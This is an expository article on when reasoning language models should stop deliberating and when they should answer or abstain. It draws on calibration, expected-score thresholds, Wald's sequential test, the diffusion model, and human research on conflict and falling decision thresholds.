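# Decision thresholds for deliberation in reasoning models: should stakes and conflict raise them?

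## What an evidence threshold is and why stakes might change it

In psychology and statistics, an evidence threshold is the amount of evidence at which a decision-maker stops deliberating and commits to an answer. A doctor who orders one more scan before operating has not yet reached her threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes decisions slower but more accurate. Psychologists have long used the idea to explain how people trade speed against accuracy, most precisely in the diffusion model, which the next section covers. A similar problem now arises in artificial intelligence, because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and something has to determine when that reasoning ends.

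### Reasoning traces and thinking budgets

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, about three-quarters of an English word by OpenAI's estimate. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka defines a reasoning model as a language model that works through a task step by step in an intermediate text before answering, and he warns against taking the word "reasoning" too literally. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace. Developers train models to produce useful traces largely through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. In the best-known published case, DeepSeek-R1, the reward depended on the final answer and the format, and Raschka notes that this was enough for the model to learn to backtrack and correct itself.

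*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) briefly describes the mechanics. The model normally generates the trace token by token until it produces a special marker that ends the thinking. It then generates the answer, which depends on both the question and the trace. Software outside the model can also insert the marker before the model does, say after 2,000 tokens, and the model will answer from whatever it has worked out by then. This is called an early exit.

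OpenAI tells developers to expect a reasoning trace to run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words of English. The developer pays for these tokens, which the user generally doesn't see.

The thinking budget is the number of tokens allowed for the trace, or the setting that governs that number. Google Cloud lets developers cap thinking tokens for its models before Gemini 3; from Gemini 3 on, they choose a thinking level instead. OpenAI's effort settings run from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate hard cap limits the total output. The amount of thinking within a level still varies between requests. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude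 models assess how complex each request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer.

That description covers a question's complexity but not how much harm a wrong answer could do. Whether a child can take two particular medicines together may be a simple question, but the consequences of getting it wrong could be terrible. OpenAI does recommend high effort for "high-value tasks", among others, but the developer has to judge the value and choose the setting.

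### Favouring an answer, stopping, and answering

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered Perfect Guard Group Buy. All three were wrong. A reply like these involves three decisions, and a system can get one right and another wrong.

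One decision a reasoning model makes is which answer to favour. At any point in a reasoning trace, some candidate has the most support, and an experimenter can find out which by cutting the trace there and making the model answer. Evidence changes that support, and here it means anything that shifts the probability that a candidate is right. It may come from outside, in a document or a search result, or from the model's own computation. Checking a multiplication adds no new facts about the world, but it can make a doubtful answer nearly certain.

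Another decision is when to stop thinking. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of a method for this. At chosen checkpoints, a component called a verifier reads the trace so far and measures readiness, for example by a confidence score or the agreement among several provisional answers. A rule then uses this measure to decide whether to stop or continue. The stopping threshold is the level at which the rule stops the trace.

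*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) shows why the decision to stop reasoning should depend on how a model's current answer compares with the answer that more reasoning would lead to, not only on whether the current answer is probably right. For example, two traces might each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer if the model carries on, but the answer it would give now has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now helps in the first trace and hurts in the second. Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, or that makes the answer worse.

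The remaining decision is whether to answer at all. A system can finish thinking with a clear favourite and still abstain, either by replying "I don't know" or by handing the question to a person. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats abstention as a second stage that follows the choice of an answer. The researchers tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then retested them on the same questions with the option to abstain. They used the results to estimate an implicit threshold, the confidence below which a model tends to abstain.

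Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, points out that theories of decision-making distinguish the current state of the evidence from the rule for stopping, and that theories of metacognition distinguish monitoring one's uncertainty from controlling one's effort. For example, two people can agree about which problems are hard, but one may give up on them while the other keeps working.

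### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. A language model's confidence can be read from the probabilities of its output tokens, its internal states, or a number it outputs when asked. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a common method in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They show the model a question with a candidate answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of the next token being "True" and "False".

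The result is a number between 0 and 1, but it can be read as a probability of being right only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is actually right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. If 80 of the answers are right, the model is well calibrated, at least at that confidence level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers can often correct such a gap by fitting an adjustment on questions with known answers (Terven and colleagues used 500), but an adjustment fitted on one kind of question may not work for another.

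However, calibration alone is not enough to decide which answers to withhold. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores give no basis for withholding one answer rather than another. Confidence also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

### The answering threshold

Now put a price on mistakes. Let a right answer earn 1 point, let a wrong one cost *C* points, and let abstention earn nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

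*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *C* = *p*(1 + *C*) − *C*.

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is the better choice exactly when *p*(1 + *C*) is larger than *C*, that is, when

*p* > *C*/(1 + *C*).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the same formula to propose benchmarks whose questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. The underlying rule is much older. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits it to work by Chow in 1970.

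| Cost of a wrong answer (*C*) | Answering threshold | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.952 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.0% |

The row for zero describes an ordinary exam with no marks off for wrong answers, so a blank answer can never score better than a guess. Kalai and colleagues find that most popular benchmarks for language models work this way too. From *C* = 20 to *C* = 100, the threshold rises by less than four percentage points. To meet the higher threshold, though, the system has to cut its chance of error to about a fifth of what it was, as the last column shows, and its confidence has to be accurate enough to tell 95% from 99%.

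Bad calibration can greatly lower a model's score here. With *C* = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the model that reported 80% on all 100 questions should answer every one. If 80 answers are right, it scores 80 − 60 = 20. If 60 are right, it scores 60 − 120 = −60, which is worse than if it had answered none.

The threshold depends on the penalty for an error relative to the gain from a right answer, so "stakes" here means that ratio, not how momentous the question feels. If a right answer earns *G* points instead of 1, the threshold becomes *C*/(*G* + *C*), and a question with 20 points to win and 20 to lose has a threshold of 0.5, the same as a question with 1 to win and 1 to lose. Abstaining can also do harm, because someone who needed an answer goes without. If abstaining loses *A* points and a right answer again earns 1, the threshold falls to (*C* − *A*)/(1 + *C*). With *C* = 20 and *A*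 = 5, that is about 0.71, compared with 0.952 when abstaining has no penalty.

The formula also depends on some assumptions. According to Moon, a model can benefit from following a stated threshold only if it is able to abstain, applies the threshold to a probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability.

### Two ways to raise a threshold

"Raise the threshold when the stakes are high" can mean either demanding more confidence before answering or spending more thought before stopping. People tend to do both at once, which is probably why the two are easy to confuse.

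Suppose someone knows a fair amount about mushrooms, and a friend sends her a photograph of a basketful and asks whether they are safe to eat. She looks for five seconds, thinks they are very likely chanterelles, and replies that the friend shouldn't eat them on her word. She thought very little, but required a lot of confidence before she would call them safe. That evening the same photograph appears in a pub quiz. She spends the full ten minutes studying the gills and the colour of the stem, wavers, and writes down a name she thinks has a 60% chance of being right. She required little confidence this time, even though she thought for much longer, because a wrong answer in the quiz scores no worse than a blank.

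The arithmetic above is the case for demanding more confidence. The case for spending more thought needs a further step, because the formula treats *p* as fixed and thinking may change it. Suppose that a system has to answer, and that more reasoning would raise its chance of being right from 0.70 to 0.75. The gain in expected score is the improvement multiplied by (1 + *C*), which is 0.10 points when *C* = 1 and 1.05 points when *C* = 20. If the time and money spent on the extra reasoning are equivalent to half a point, the reasoning is worthwhile when *C* = 20 but not when *C* = 1. The option to abstain complicates this calculation. *When to Think Deeply* (2026) describes a system that makes a comparison of this general kind. It produces a quick answer first, and moves on to slow reasoning only when the expected correction justifies the extra resources.

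There is a good argument for letting stakes raise the stopping threshold, but it depends heavily on extra thought improving accuracy, as in the step from 0.70 to 0.75. Stakes multiply the value of that improvement, so they add nothing when there is none. If extra thought tends to make the model abandon right answers, high stakes are a reason to stop sooner. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a correct answer at one point in a trace may be gone later, so the improvement needs measuring.

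### Kinds of conflict

The other proposed reason to raise a threshold is conflict in the query, and the word covers several situations.

Sometimes two incompatible answers both have strong support. For example, a model might solve a probability puzzle one way and get 1/3, then another way and get 1/2, with each derivation looking sound. At least one derivation contains a mistake, and more reasoning might find it.

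Sometimes sources disagree, as when one report dates a factory fire to March and another to May, or when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Terven and colleagues cite a distinction between errors that conflict with facts about the world and errors that conflict with the supplied context or instructions. When a document in the prompt is wrong, a model has to make one of these errors, either by repeating the falsehood or by departing from the text it was supposed to use. With more reasoning, a model can weigh dates and authorship, but this won't help it decide between two reports that give no clue to their reliability.

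Sometimes instructions conflict. For example, a company's standing instructions require a model to reply only in English, and a customer asks for a reply in French. The model needs a ranking of whose instructions come first, or a chance to ask, because there may be no hidden fact to uncover.

Choosing between options of nearly equal value feels similar to making a high-stakes choice, but less depends on the outcome. Someone can spend an hour deciding between two almost equally good hotels, though more thought would gain them little because they lose almost nothing by picking the worse one. A person choosing between two dosages may be just as undecided and have a great deal to lose.

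Conflict also differs from plain ignorance, though both can produce the same confidence. A model may put 50% on one of two answers because it has strong arguments for both, or because it has no idea which is right. The answering threshold is the same in both cases, which seems right for deciding whether to answer. It is less clear that the two cases should be treated alike when deciding whether to stop reasoning, since the model can examine strong arguments further but may have nothing to examine if it is ignorant. Whether conflict should raise a threshold, beyond any effect it already has on confidence, is therefore a separate question from whether stakes should.

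Should a reasoning model set a higher threshold when a mistake would have serious consequences or when the query contains conflict? If so, should it raise the confidence required before it answers, the amount of reasoning it does before it stops, or both?

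## The diffusion model: how the cost of an error sets the threshold

In one simple case, we can calculate exactly whether higher stakes justify more thought. There are two possible answers, evidence arrives at a steady rate, and taking longer carries a penalty. Statisticians began working on this case in the 1940s, and psychologists later adopted the result as a model of how people decide.

### Wald's test

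Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and a gambler tosses it to find out which. After each toss she calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the coin favours heads, divided by their probability if it favours tails. A head multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a tail divides it by 1.5. If the two biases were equally likely at the start, the ratio is also the odds that the coin favours heads.

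She picks an upper and a lower limit in advance and stops as soon as the ratio reaches either. With limits of 19 and 1/19, she will be at least 95% sure when she stops. She therefore waits until one side leads by eight, because 1.5 to the power of 8 is about 25.6, while a lead of seven gives only 17.1. Her chance of being wrong is then 3.8%, and she needs 37 tosses on average. If she had fixed the number of tosses in advance, she would have needed about 75 for the same accuracy. She needs fewer tosses on average because she can stop early when the sequence is lopsided.

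This is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no test with equal or lower error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

The proof assumes that each hypothesis gives exact probabilities for the observations, and that each observation is independent of the earlier ones given the hypothesis. If the bias might be 60% or might be 51%, the gambler doesn't know what to multiply her odds by after each toss. The theorem also doesn't determine where to put the limits. Whether she should stop at odds of 19 or 1,000 depends on how much a mistake would cost her and how much she pays for each toss.

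### From tosses to a continuous stream

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each head moves a running total up by about 0.41 and each tail moves it down by the same amount. The total zigzags, but tends to move in the direction of the coin's bias. If the tosses become more frequent and each one less informative, the zigzag approaches a continuous random path:

d*x* = *A* d*t* + *c* d*W*

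Here *x* is the evidence so far, starting at zero, and *A* is the drift, the average rate at which evidence moves towards one answer. The term d*W* is random noise, and *c* sets its size. The decision-maker chooses one answer when *x* reaches +*z* and the other when it reaches −*z*. This is the diffusion model, and *z* is its stopping threshold. For now, we assume the drift points towards the right answer.

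Roger Ratcliff introduced the model to psychology in 1978. In a typical experiment, a participant watches a cloud of moving dots and reports whether more of them are going left or right. The simplest version of the model predicts that wrong responses take as long as right ones, but people's errors are often slower, so Ratcliff let the drift vary from trial to trial. Neuroscientists later recorded cells in monkeys' brains whose activity climbed faster when more of the dots moved in the same direction, and reached about the same level just before each choice. The model is still a standard tool. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues trained a neural network to fit it and related models to data in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026).

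Psychologists find the diffusion model useful because it separates ability from caution. Stronger drift makes responses faster and more accurate, while a higher threshold makes them slower and more accurate, so researchers can tell which has changed by looking at response times and errors together. Ratcliff, quoted in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024), assumed that people move their thresholds in response to payoffs and instructions. The model can also be used to calculate the best thresholds.

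### The best threshold for a given cost

Let *C* be the cost of an error compared with a right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, *C* = 10. Let *k* be the cost of a unit of time, and suppose the decision-maker has to answer eventually.

Two more quantities simplify the algebra. One is *a* = (*A*/*c*)², which measures how quickly the evidence becomes informative, so a higher *a* means an easier problem. The other is *u*, the log-odds of being right on reaching the threshold, which equals 2*Az*/*c*². By the definition of log-odds,

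error rate = 1/(1 + *e*^*u*).

The average time to reach a threshold is

mean time = (*u*/2*a*) × tanh(*u*/2).

The first factor is distance divided by speed, *z*/*A*, in the new symbols. The second lies between 0 and 1 and corrects for noise, which often carries the path to a threshold early when the thresholds are close together.

The aim is to minimise *k* × mean time + *C* × error rate. Raising *u* slightly adds to the cost of time at the rate (*k*/2*a*) × [tanh(*u*/2) + (*u*/2)/cosh²(*u*/2)], and reduces the expected cost of errors at the rate *C*/(4 cosh²(*u*/2)). At the best threshold these are equal. Multiplying both by 4*a* cosh²(*u*/2)/*k* leaves

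sinh *u* + *u* = *aC*/*k*.

The left side always rises with *u*, so there is exactly one solution, and a higher *C* always raises the threshold. Gonçalves derives a more general pair of equations for unequal payoffs, which reduce to this one when the two kinds of error have the same cost.

With *a* = 1 and *k* = 1, the best thresholds give these results:

| Cost of an error (*C*) | Error rate | Mean time | Cost of time plus expected cost of errors |
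|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4% | 1.17 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.52% | 2.59 | 3.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 3.79 | 4.30 |

The stakes rise a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the mean time only a little more than triples. Each tenfold increase in stakes adds a roughly constant amount of time: 1.42 units for the first step, 1.20 for the second, and about 1.15 as the stakes rise further. This is because evidence accumulates on a logarithmic scale. When *u* is large, sinh *u* is close to half of *e*^*u*, so *u* is close to the logarithm of 2*aC*/*k*, and multiplying *C* by ten adds a fixed amount to that logarithm.

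Underestimating the stakes when setting the threshold is much worse than overestimating them. Someone who uses the threshold for *C* = 10 when an error costs 1,000 can expect to lose about 65 points instead of 4.3. Someone who uses the threshold for *C* = 1,000 when an error costs 10 can expect to lose 3.8 instead of 1.8. If the stakes are uncertain, this is a reason to err on the side of thinking too long, at least on problems of this difficulty and provided that thinking leads towards the right answer.

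### Why nearly hopeless problems deserve little time

The time worth spending on a problem also depends on its difficulty. The next table gives the mean time at the best threshold, with the error rate in brackets, again with *k* = 1.

| Strength of evidence (*a*) | *C* = 10 | *C* = 100 | *C* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (easy) | 0.26 (0.52%) | 0.38 (0.05%) | 0.50 (0.005%) |
| 1 | 1.17 (6.4%) | 2.59 (0.52%) | 3.79 (0.05%) |
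| 0.1 | 0.59 (38%) | 11.7 (6.4%) | 25.9 (0.52%) |
| 0.01 (very hard) | 0.06 (49%) | 5.9 (38%) | 117 (6.4%) |

In the column for *C* = 10, the time rises from 0.26 to 1.17 as the problem gets harder, then falls to 0.59 and then 0.06. On the hardest problem, the best policy is close to guessing immediately. Thinking for 1.8 units there would cut the error rate from 50% to about 43%, which gains 0.67 points but loses 1.8 points to the extra time. If the model can abstain, an early "I don't know" may be better than a guess.

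Gonçalves proves that this inverted U is a general feature of the model. As the evidence gets stronger, accuracy always improves, but the expected decision time first rises and then falls. Stronger evidence makes it worth aiming for higher confidence, which takes longer, but it also makes any given level of confidence quicker to reach. The first effect is larger on very hard problems and the second on easy ones. Gonçalves also shows that the time is non-monotone under a much wider class of assumptions about the cost of information, though not always with a single peak.

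The length of a deliberation is therefore poor evidence of how hard a problem is, since a short one may mean that the problem was trivial or that it wasn't worth attempting. In Gonçalves's model, more able people, who find effort less burdensome, are always more accurate, but they are faster than others on simple problems and slower on very complex ones. If the same holds for reasoning models, a better model shouldn't think less on every problem.

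Raising the stakes tenfold adds a constant amount of time in the top two rows of the table, but not in the bottom row. There, raising *C* from 10 to 100 multiplies the time by more than 90, because a problem that wasn't worth working on becomes worth it. At any given stakes in this model, the best policy deliberates longest on problems where it still errs about 13.5% of the time. With *C* = 10 those are problems with *a* near 0.5, and with *C* = 1,000 they are a hundred times harder by the same measure. Higher stakes therefore have their greatest effect on problems that are hard but not impossible.

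### Reward rate

The derivation so far takes the penalty per unit of time, *k*, as given. In a laboratory, a participant usually works through many short trials, so taking longer on one trial leaves less time to earn points on the next. The usual criterion there is the reward rate, the average reward per unit of total time.

Suppose a right response earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each trial includes a fixed time *D* outside the decision, for instance the pause before the next set of dots. The threshold that maximises the reward rate satisfies

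*e*^*u* + *u* = 1 + 2*aD*.

The reward rate includes no explicit penalty for errors, but a mistake still wastes the trial. With *a* = 1 and a pause of 1 unit, the error rate at the best threshold is 31%. With a pause of 10 units it is 5%, because each wasted trial takes much more time. Maximising the reward rate gives the same threshold as minimising the earlier sum with *k* set equal to the best achievable reward rate, so time is weighted by what it could earn elsewhere.

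The best decision time also follows an inverted U. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes a curve that Bogacz and colleagues derived in 2006, which gives the best decision time for each level of accuracy as a share of *D*, the rest of the trial. With no signal, a participant should respond at once, gathering little or no evidence, to leave time for more trials. The best decision time peaks at about 19% of *D*, where the error rate is between 17% and 18%.

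*Of monkeys and men* reviews studies in which participants set their thresholds close to the values that maximise reward rate. In some of these studies, though, a number of participants set them too high, at least before they knew the task well, as if they valued accuracy for its own sake. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) compared sessions with a fixed number of trials with equivalent sessions of a fixed length, and found that people optimised reward rate at least as well when the number of trials was fixed.

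The most direct evidence about stakes comes from *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, which varied both the reward for a right response and the penalty for a wrong one. In a diffusion model fitted to the responses, larger penalties went with higher thresholds, and larger rewards went with lower thresholds and stronger drift. A larger reward can favor less caution because it makes time more valuable and the penalty less important by comparison. The paper's reward-rate model predicted the same pattern.

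Reward rate is a sensible aim when the questions are many, similar and individually unimportant. It is a poor aim when a single mistake could be irreversible, because answering a hundred more questions quickly doesn't make up for recommending a fatal dose. A company running a reasoning model could draw on both criteria by setting *C* according to the harm a wrong answer to the particular question would do, and *k* according to what the same computing time would be worth on other people's questions.

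### Where the evidence isn't fresh

In the diffusion model, each moment brings new evidence that is independent of what came before. A reasoning model without a search tool works from the same prompt and trained network throughout. Its reasoning steps can still change the probability that an answer is right, as a calculation does, but they may repeat one another.

The effect of such repetition is easiest to calculate for separate attempts at a question. *Model Capability Dominates (2026)* gives a formula for how many independent attempts *N* correlated ones are worth, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and a million are worth about 3.3. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents (2026)* finds a similar limit for panels of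 models. Shared errors leave a chance of failure that adding members can't remove, and they can also change the best voting threshold when wrongly accepting something and wrongly rejecting it aren't equally bad. Shared errors also weaken Wald's test if a developer applies it to a tally of sampled answers as though they were independent.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examines how beliefs change within a single reasoning trace. In ideal reasoning, the current belief should not predict the direction of the change. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim and expects to be 80% sure after more thought should be 80% sure already. A separate model rated how strongly a language model favoured a claim at the beginning and end of its reasoning, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. Across the models tested, the initial leaning predicted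 the change, and models tended to become surer of whatever they had favoured at the start. On the forecasting questions, whose answers later became known, a stronger tendency to do this was associated with less accurate forecasts.

This property matters for thresholds because the link between confidence and error depends on it. In the diffusion model, a decision-maker who stops at 94% confidence is wrong 6% of the time. If confidence rises partly because it was already high, the error rate at 94% will be higher than 6%, and raising the threshold to 99% may lengthen the trace without bringing the error rate down to 1%. However, He et al. measured the beliefs that models expressed in text and chose questions without a checkable derivation, so their result may not carry over to mathematics.

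Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven language models a task much like the coin problem. The models saw between 20 and 60 letters, one per turn, and had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. The best method is to keep a running difference between the two counts, weighting every letter equally. Without a reasoning trace, the models did little better than chance and gave far too much weight to the last few letters. They weighted the letters almost evenly when they had a trace. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models usually went back and recounted the letters.

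Reasoning therefore helped the models combine evidence properly, but trace length didn't follow the diffusion model's pattern. Traces got much longer as the number of letters increased, but only slightly shorter as the difference between the two counts became clearer. The models had to wait for the last letter before answering, so the experiment doesn't test when a model would choose to stop collecting evidence. It does show that much of a trace can consist of working through the material. In long multiplication, an extreme case, the calculation may reveal little about the answer until it is finished. For work like that, stakes matter mainly in deciding whether to start and whether to check the result.

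### When difficulty is unknown

The inverted U requires the decision-maker to recognise, at least roughly, how hard the problem is. Gonçalves states this assumption and notes that the standard diffusion model, with the same evidence threshold for every problem, could represent someone who can't tell. Such a person spends longer on harder problems across the whole range of difficulty. With the right threshold for *a* = 1 and *C* = 10, the mean times for the four levels of difficulty, from easy to very hard, are 0.42, 1.17, 1.70 and 1.79.

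Demanding the same confidence on every problem can be far more wasteful. Someone who insisted on being 94% sure of the hardest problem would think for 117 units to avoid an error that costs 10, when an early guess has an expected cost of 4.9. A fixed confidence threshold causes the same waste in a reasoning model if the model meets questions it has almost no chance of solving. The designer can limit this waste by capping thinking time or by lowering the threshold as time passes. A falling threshold can be the best policy when problems vary in difficulty and the difficulty only becomes apparent during deliberation.

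### When the drift points the wrong way

When stakes are high, the diffusion model's most important assumption is that evidence tends towards the right answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this indirectly by comparing two language models' answers with reasoning mode on and off. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode. With reasoning on, the share of questions with fewer than half the answers right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over both models and five benchmarks. But the remaining errors were more alike. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons. Nine of these had enough problems with errors in both modes for a like-for-like test, and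 the increase remained in all nine.

Althoubi looked at final answers, not how support for them built up during a trace, so other explanations are possible. Still, we would expect this pattern if reasoning drifts towards the right answer on most questions and towards a particular wrong answer on some of the rest.

The diffusion model can show what that would do to the best threshold. Suppose that on a fraction *w* of questions the drift is just as strong but points to the wrong answer, and that the decision-maker can't tell which questions these are. The error rate becomes *w* + (1 − 2*w*)/(1 + *e*^*u*), and the condition for the best threshold becomes

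sinh *u* + *u* = (1 − 2*w*)*aC*/*k*.

If half the questions are misleading, the right side is zero and thinking doesn't help, and if more than half are, thinking does harm. A smaller fraction barely changes the best amount of thinking but greatly increases the expected loss. With *w* = 10%, *a* = 1, *k* = 1 and *C* = 1,000, the best mean time is 3.68 instead of 3.79, while the expected loss rises from 4.3 to about 104. Almost all of that loss comes from the misleading questions, and no threshold can reduce the error rate below 10%. By the formula for the answering threshold, a system that is right 90% of the time should answer only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at most nine times the reward for a right one. If the penalty is larger, the system should abstain, however long it could go on thinking.

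## Conflict in human decisions

In the diffusion model, conflicting evidence has the same effect as weak evidence. If half of what a person knows points to one answer and half to the other, the two halves cancel and the drift is close to zero, as on any other hard problem. Many neuroscientists think the brain also has a specific response to conflict. In their account, when it detects that two incompatible responses are both strongly active, it raises the threshold for a while so that more evidence can come in before the person responds.

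### A brake in the brain

Much of the evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Some have electrodes implanted in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, to stimulate it with electrical pulses. This deep brain stimulation relieves tremor and stiffness but can make patients impulsive. Researchers can compare the same person's decisions with the stimulator on and off.

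The neuroscientist Michael Frank proposed that the subthalamic nucleus holds back all responses when several compete. He and his colleagues tested this in *Hold Your Horses* (2007) with patients on and off stimulation, other patients on and off dopamine medication, and healthy older people. Participants first learned by trial and error which symbol in each of three pairs was more often correct. The symbols were correct 80% and 20% of the time in one pair, 70% and 30% in another, and 60% and 40% in the third. The researchers then rearranged the symbols into new pairs. Choosing between the 80% and 30% symbols involved little conflict, while choosing between 80% and 70%, or between 30% and 20%, involved a lot.

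Healthy participants and patients with the stimulator off took longer to decide on the high-conflict pairs. With the stimulator on, patients sped up on those pairs. Medication didn't affect the slowing, but it impaired learning from bad outcomes.

Slower responses don't by themselves show that the threshold went up, because conflict can also slow a decision by leaving less net evidence, as *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses* points out. Cavanagh, Wiecki and colleagues (2011) tried to separate the two explanations by fitting a diffusion model to choices in the same kind of task. They tested healthy people and 14 patients, and recorded electrical activity over the medial frontal cortex, a region that many researchers think detects conflict. On high-conflict trials, stronger slow-wave activity there went with a higher fitted threshold. Stimulating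 the patients' subthalamic nucleus reversed the relationship, so that stronger frontal activity went with a lower threshold. In separate recordings from inside the brain, activity around the nucleus also increased during high-conflict choices.

The subthalamic nucleus clearly influences how long a difficult decision takes, but it probably does more than set a threshold. Herz, Zavala and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus*, found that slow activity in the nucleus predicted a higher threshold when people were being cautious, but a lower one when they weren't. *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* reports that stimulation interfered with the adjustment of the threshold only if it arrived during a short window in the deliberation. In monkeys, Rogers, Gold and Ding (2024), in *The subthalamic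 nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, found that stimulating the nucleus changed both the threshold and the accumulation of evidence.

### Why the best threshold can fall with time

Economists have given a good reason to lower the decision threshold for some hard choices. Suppose an employer has spent a week comparing two job candidates and still can't tell which is better. If one were far better, she would probably have noticed by now. The candidates are therefore likely to be about equally good, so she would lose little by choosing the wrong one and should make up her mind.

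Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki worked this out mathematically in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018). In their model, the decision-maker doesn't know the values of the two options, but knows that each comes from a normal distribution with variance *σ*². She watches two noisy streams of evidence, one for each option, which drift at rates equal to the options' values. The noise in each stream has size *α*, and each unit of time costs her *c*. She keeps a running total of the difference between the streams and should stop when it reaches, in either direction, approximately

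*b*(*t*) = 1 / [2*c*(1/*σ*² + *t*/*α*²)].

The part in round brackets is the amount of information she has about each option: 1/*σ*² from knowing the distribution and *t*/*α*² from the evidence so far. The threshold starts at *σ*²/2*c*, has halved by the time the evidence is as informative as her starting knowledge, and eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. A higher cost of time lowers the threshold throughout. A wider spread of values raises it, so it makes sense to deliberate longer over a house than over lunch. But the spread matters less over time, because she learns more from the evidence about how far apart these two options are.

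The threshold falls because the potential benefit of further thought shrinks, even if the decision-maker is no surer which option is better. Suppose the evidence has become three times as informative as her starting knowledge, and its running total is back at zero. She still considers each option equally likely to be better, as she did at the start. But her uncertainty about the gap between their values, measured by its standard deviation, has halved, and so has the expected gain from finding out which is better. In the fixed-threshold model of the previous section, however, the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer is constant, so a decision-maker whose evidence returns to zero faces the same problem she began with and the best threshold hasn't changed.

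Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, tested the theory on 23 students at the California Institute of Technology. Each saw 200 displays of 100 moving dots. Some dots moved left, some right, and the rest at random. The student chose left or right and earned money for every dot moving in the chosen direction, so mistakes cost little on displays that were hard to judge. Bhui drew the numbers of left-moving and right-moving dots from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 7, and told the students so. The stakes were tiny. By these figures, always picking the better direction instead of tossing a coin would have earned less than a cent extra per display in the first half of the experiment, and about a cent and a half in the second.

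A falling threshold fitted the behaviour of 21 of the 23 students better than a fixed one, and the theoretical formula above fitted 16 of them best. All the models described average speed and accuracy about equally well, but they differed on the slowest responses. A fixed threshold predicted some very long deliberations on the hardest displays, whereas students tended to decide sooner. Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point for each extra second a student took, after allowing for the gap in value. A falling threshold predicts this decline, though Bhui notes that variation in drift between trials can also produce it.

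Other studies have found less support for falling thresholds. Bhui cites a large reanalysis of perception experiments (Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) in which fixed thresholds generally fitted better. In a task similar to Bhui's, Oud and colleagues (2016) found that giving participants personal deadlines increased their earnings, which suggests they had been spending too long on some choices. The gain averaged only 15 cents on payments of about $18, so people may already have been close to the best policy.

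### Two strong answers or two equal options

The brain research suggests that people slow down when a choice is hard, while under the economic theory they should stop deliberating sooner. Both can be reasonable, because slowing down suits a conflict and stopping sooner suits a near tie in value. A bank clerk who can't tell whether a handwritten cheque is for £1,000 or £7,000 faces a conflict, and a mistake will cost £6,000 however long she looks at the cheque. A customer who still can't choose between two savings accounts after an hour probably faces a near tie.

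Even the clerk shouldn't keep the same threshold forever. Her lack of progress suggests that the handwriting is hard to read, and more time on a very hard problem may not be worthwhile. Bhui describes a result by Bather (1962) for problems of unknown difficulty with a fixed penalty for a mistake. The best threshold still falls with the time spent, *t*, but eventually in proportion to 1/√*t*, rather than 1/*t* as it does for the customer. At these rates, spending a hundred times as long lowers the threshold about tenfold for someone like the clerk and a hundredfold for someone like the customer. When the penalty is fixed, conflict is therefore a reason to lower the threshold more slowly.

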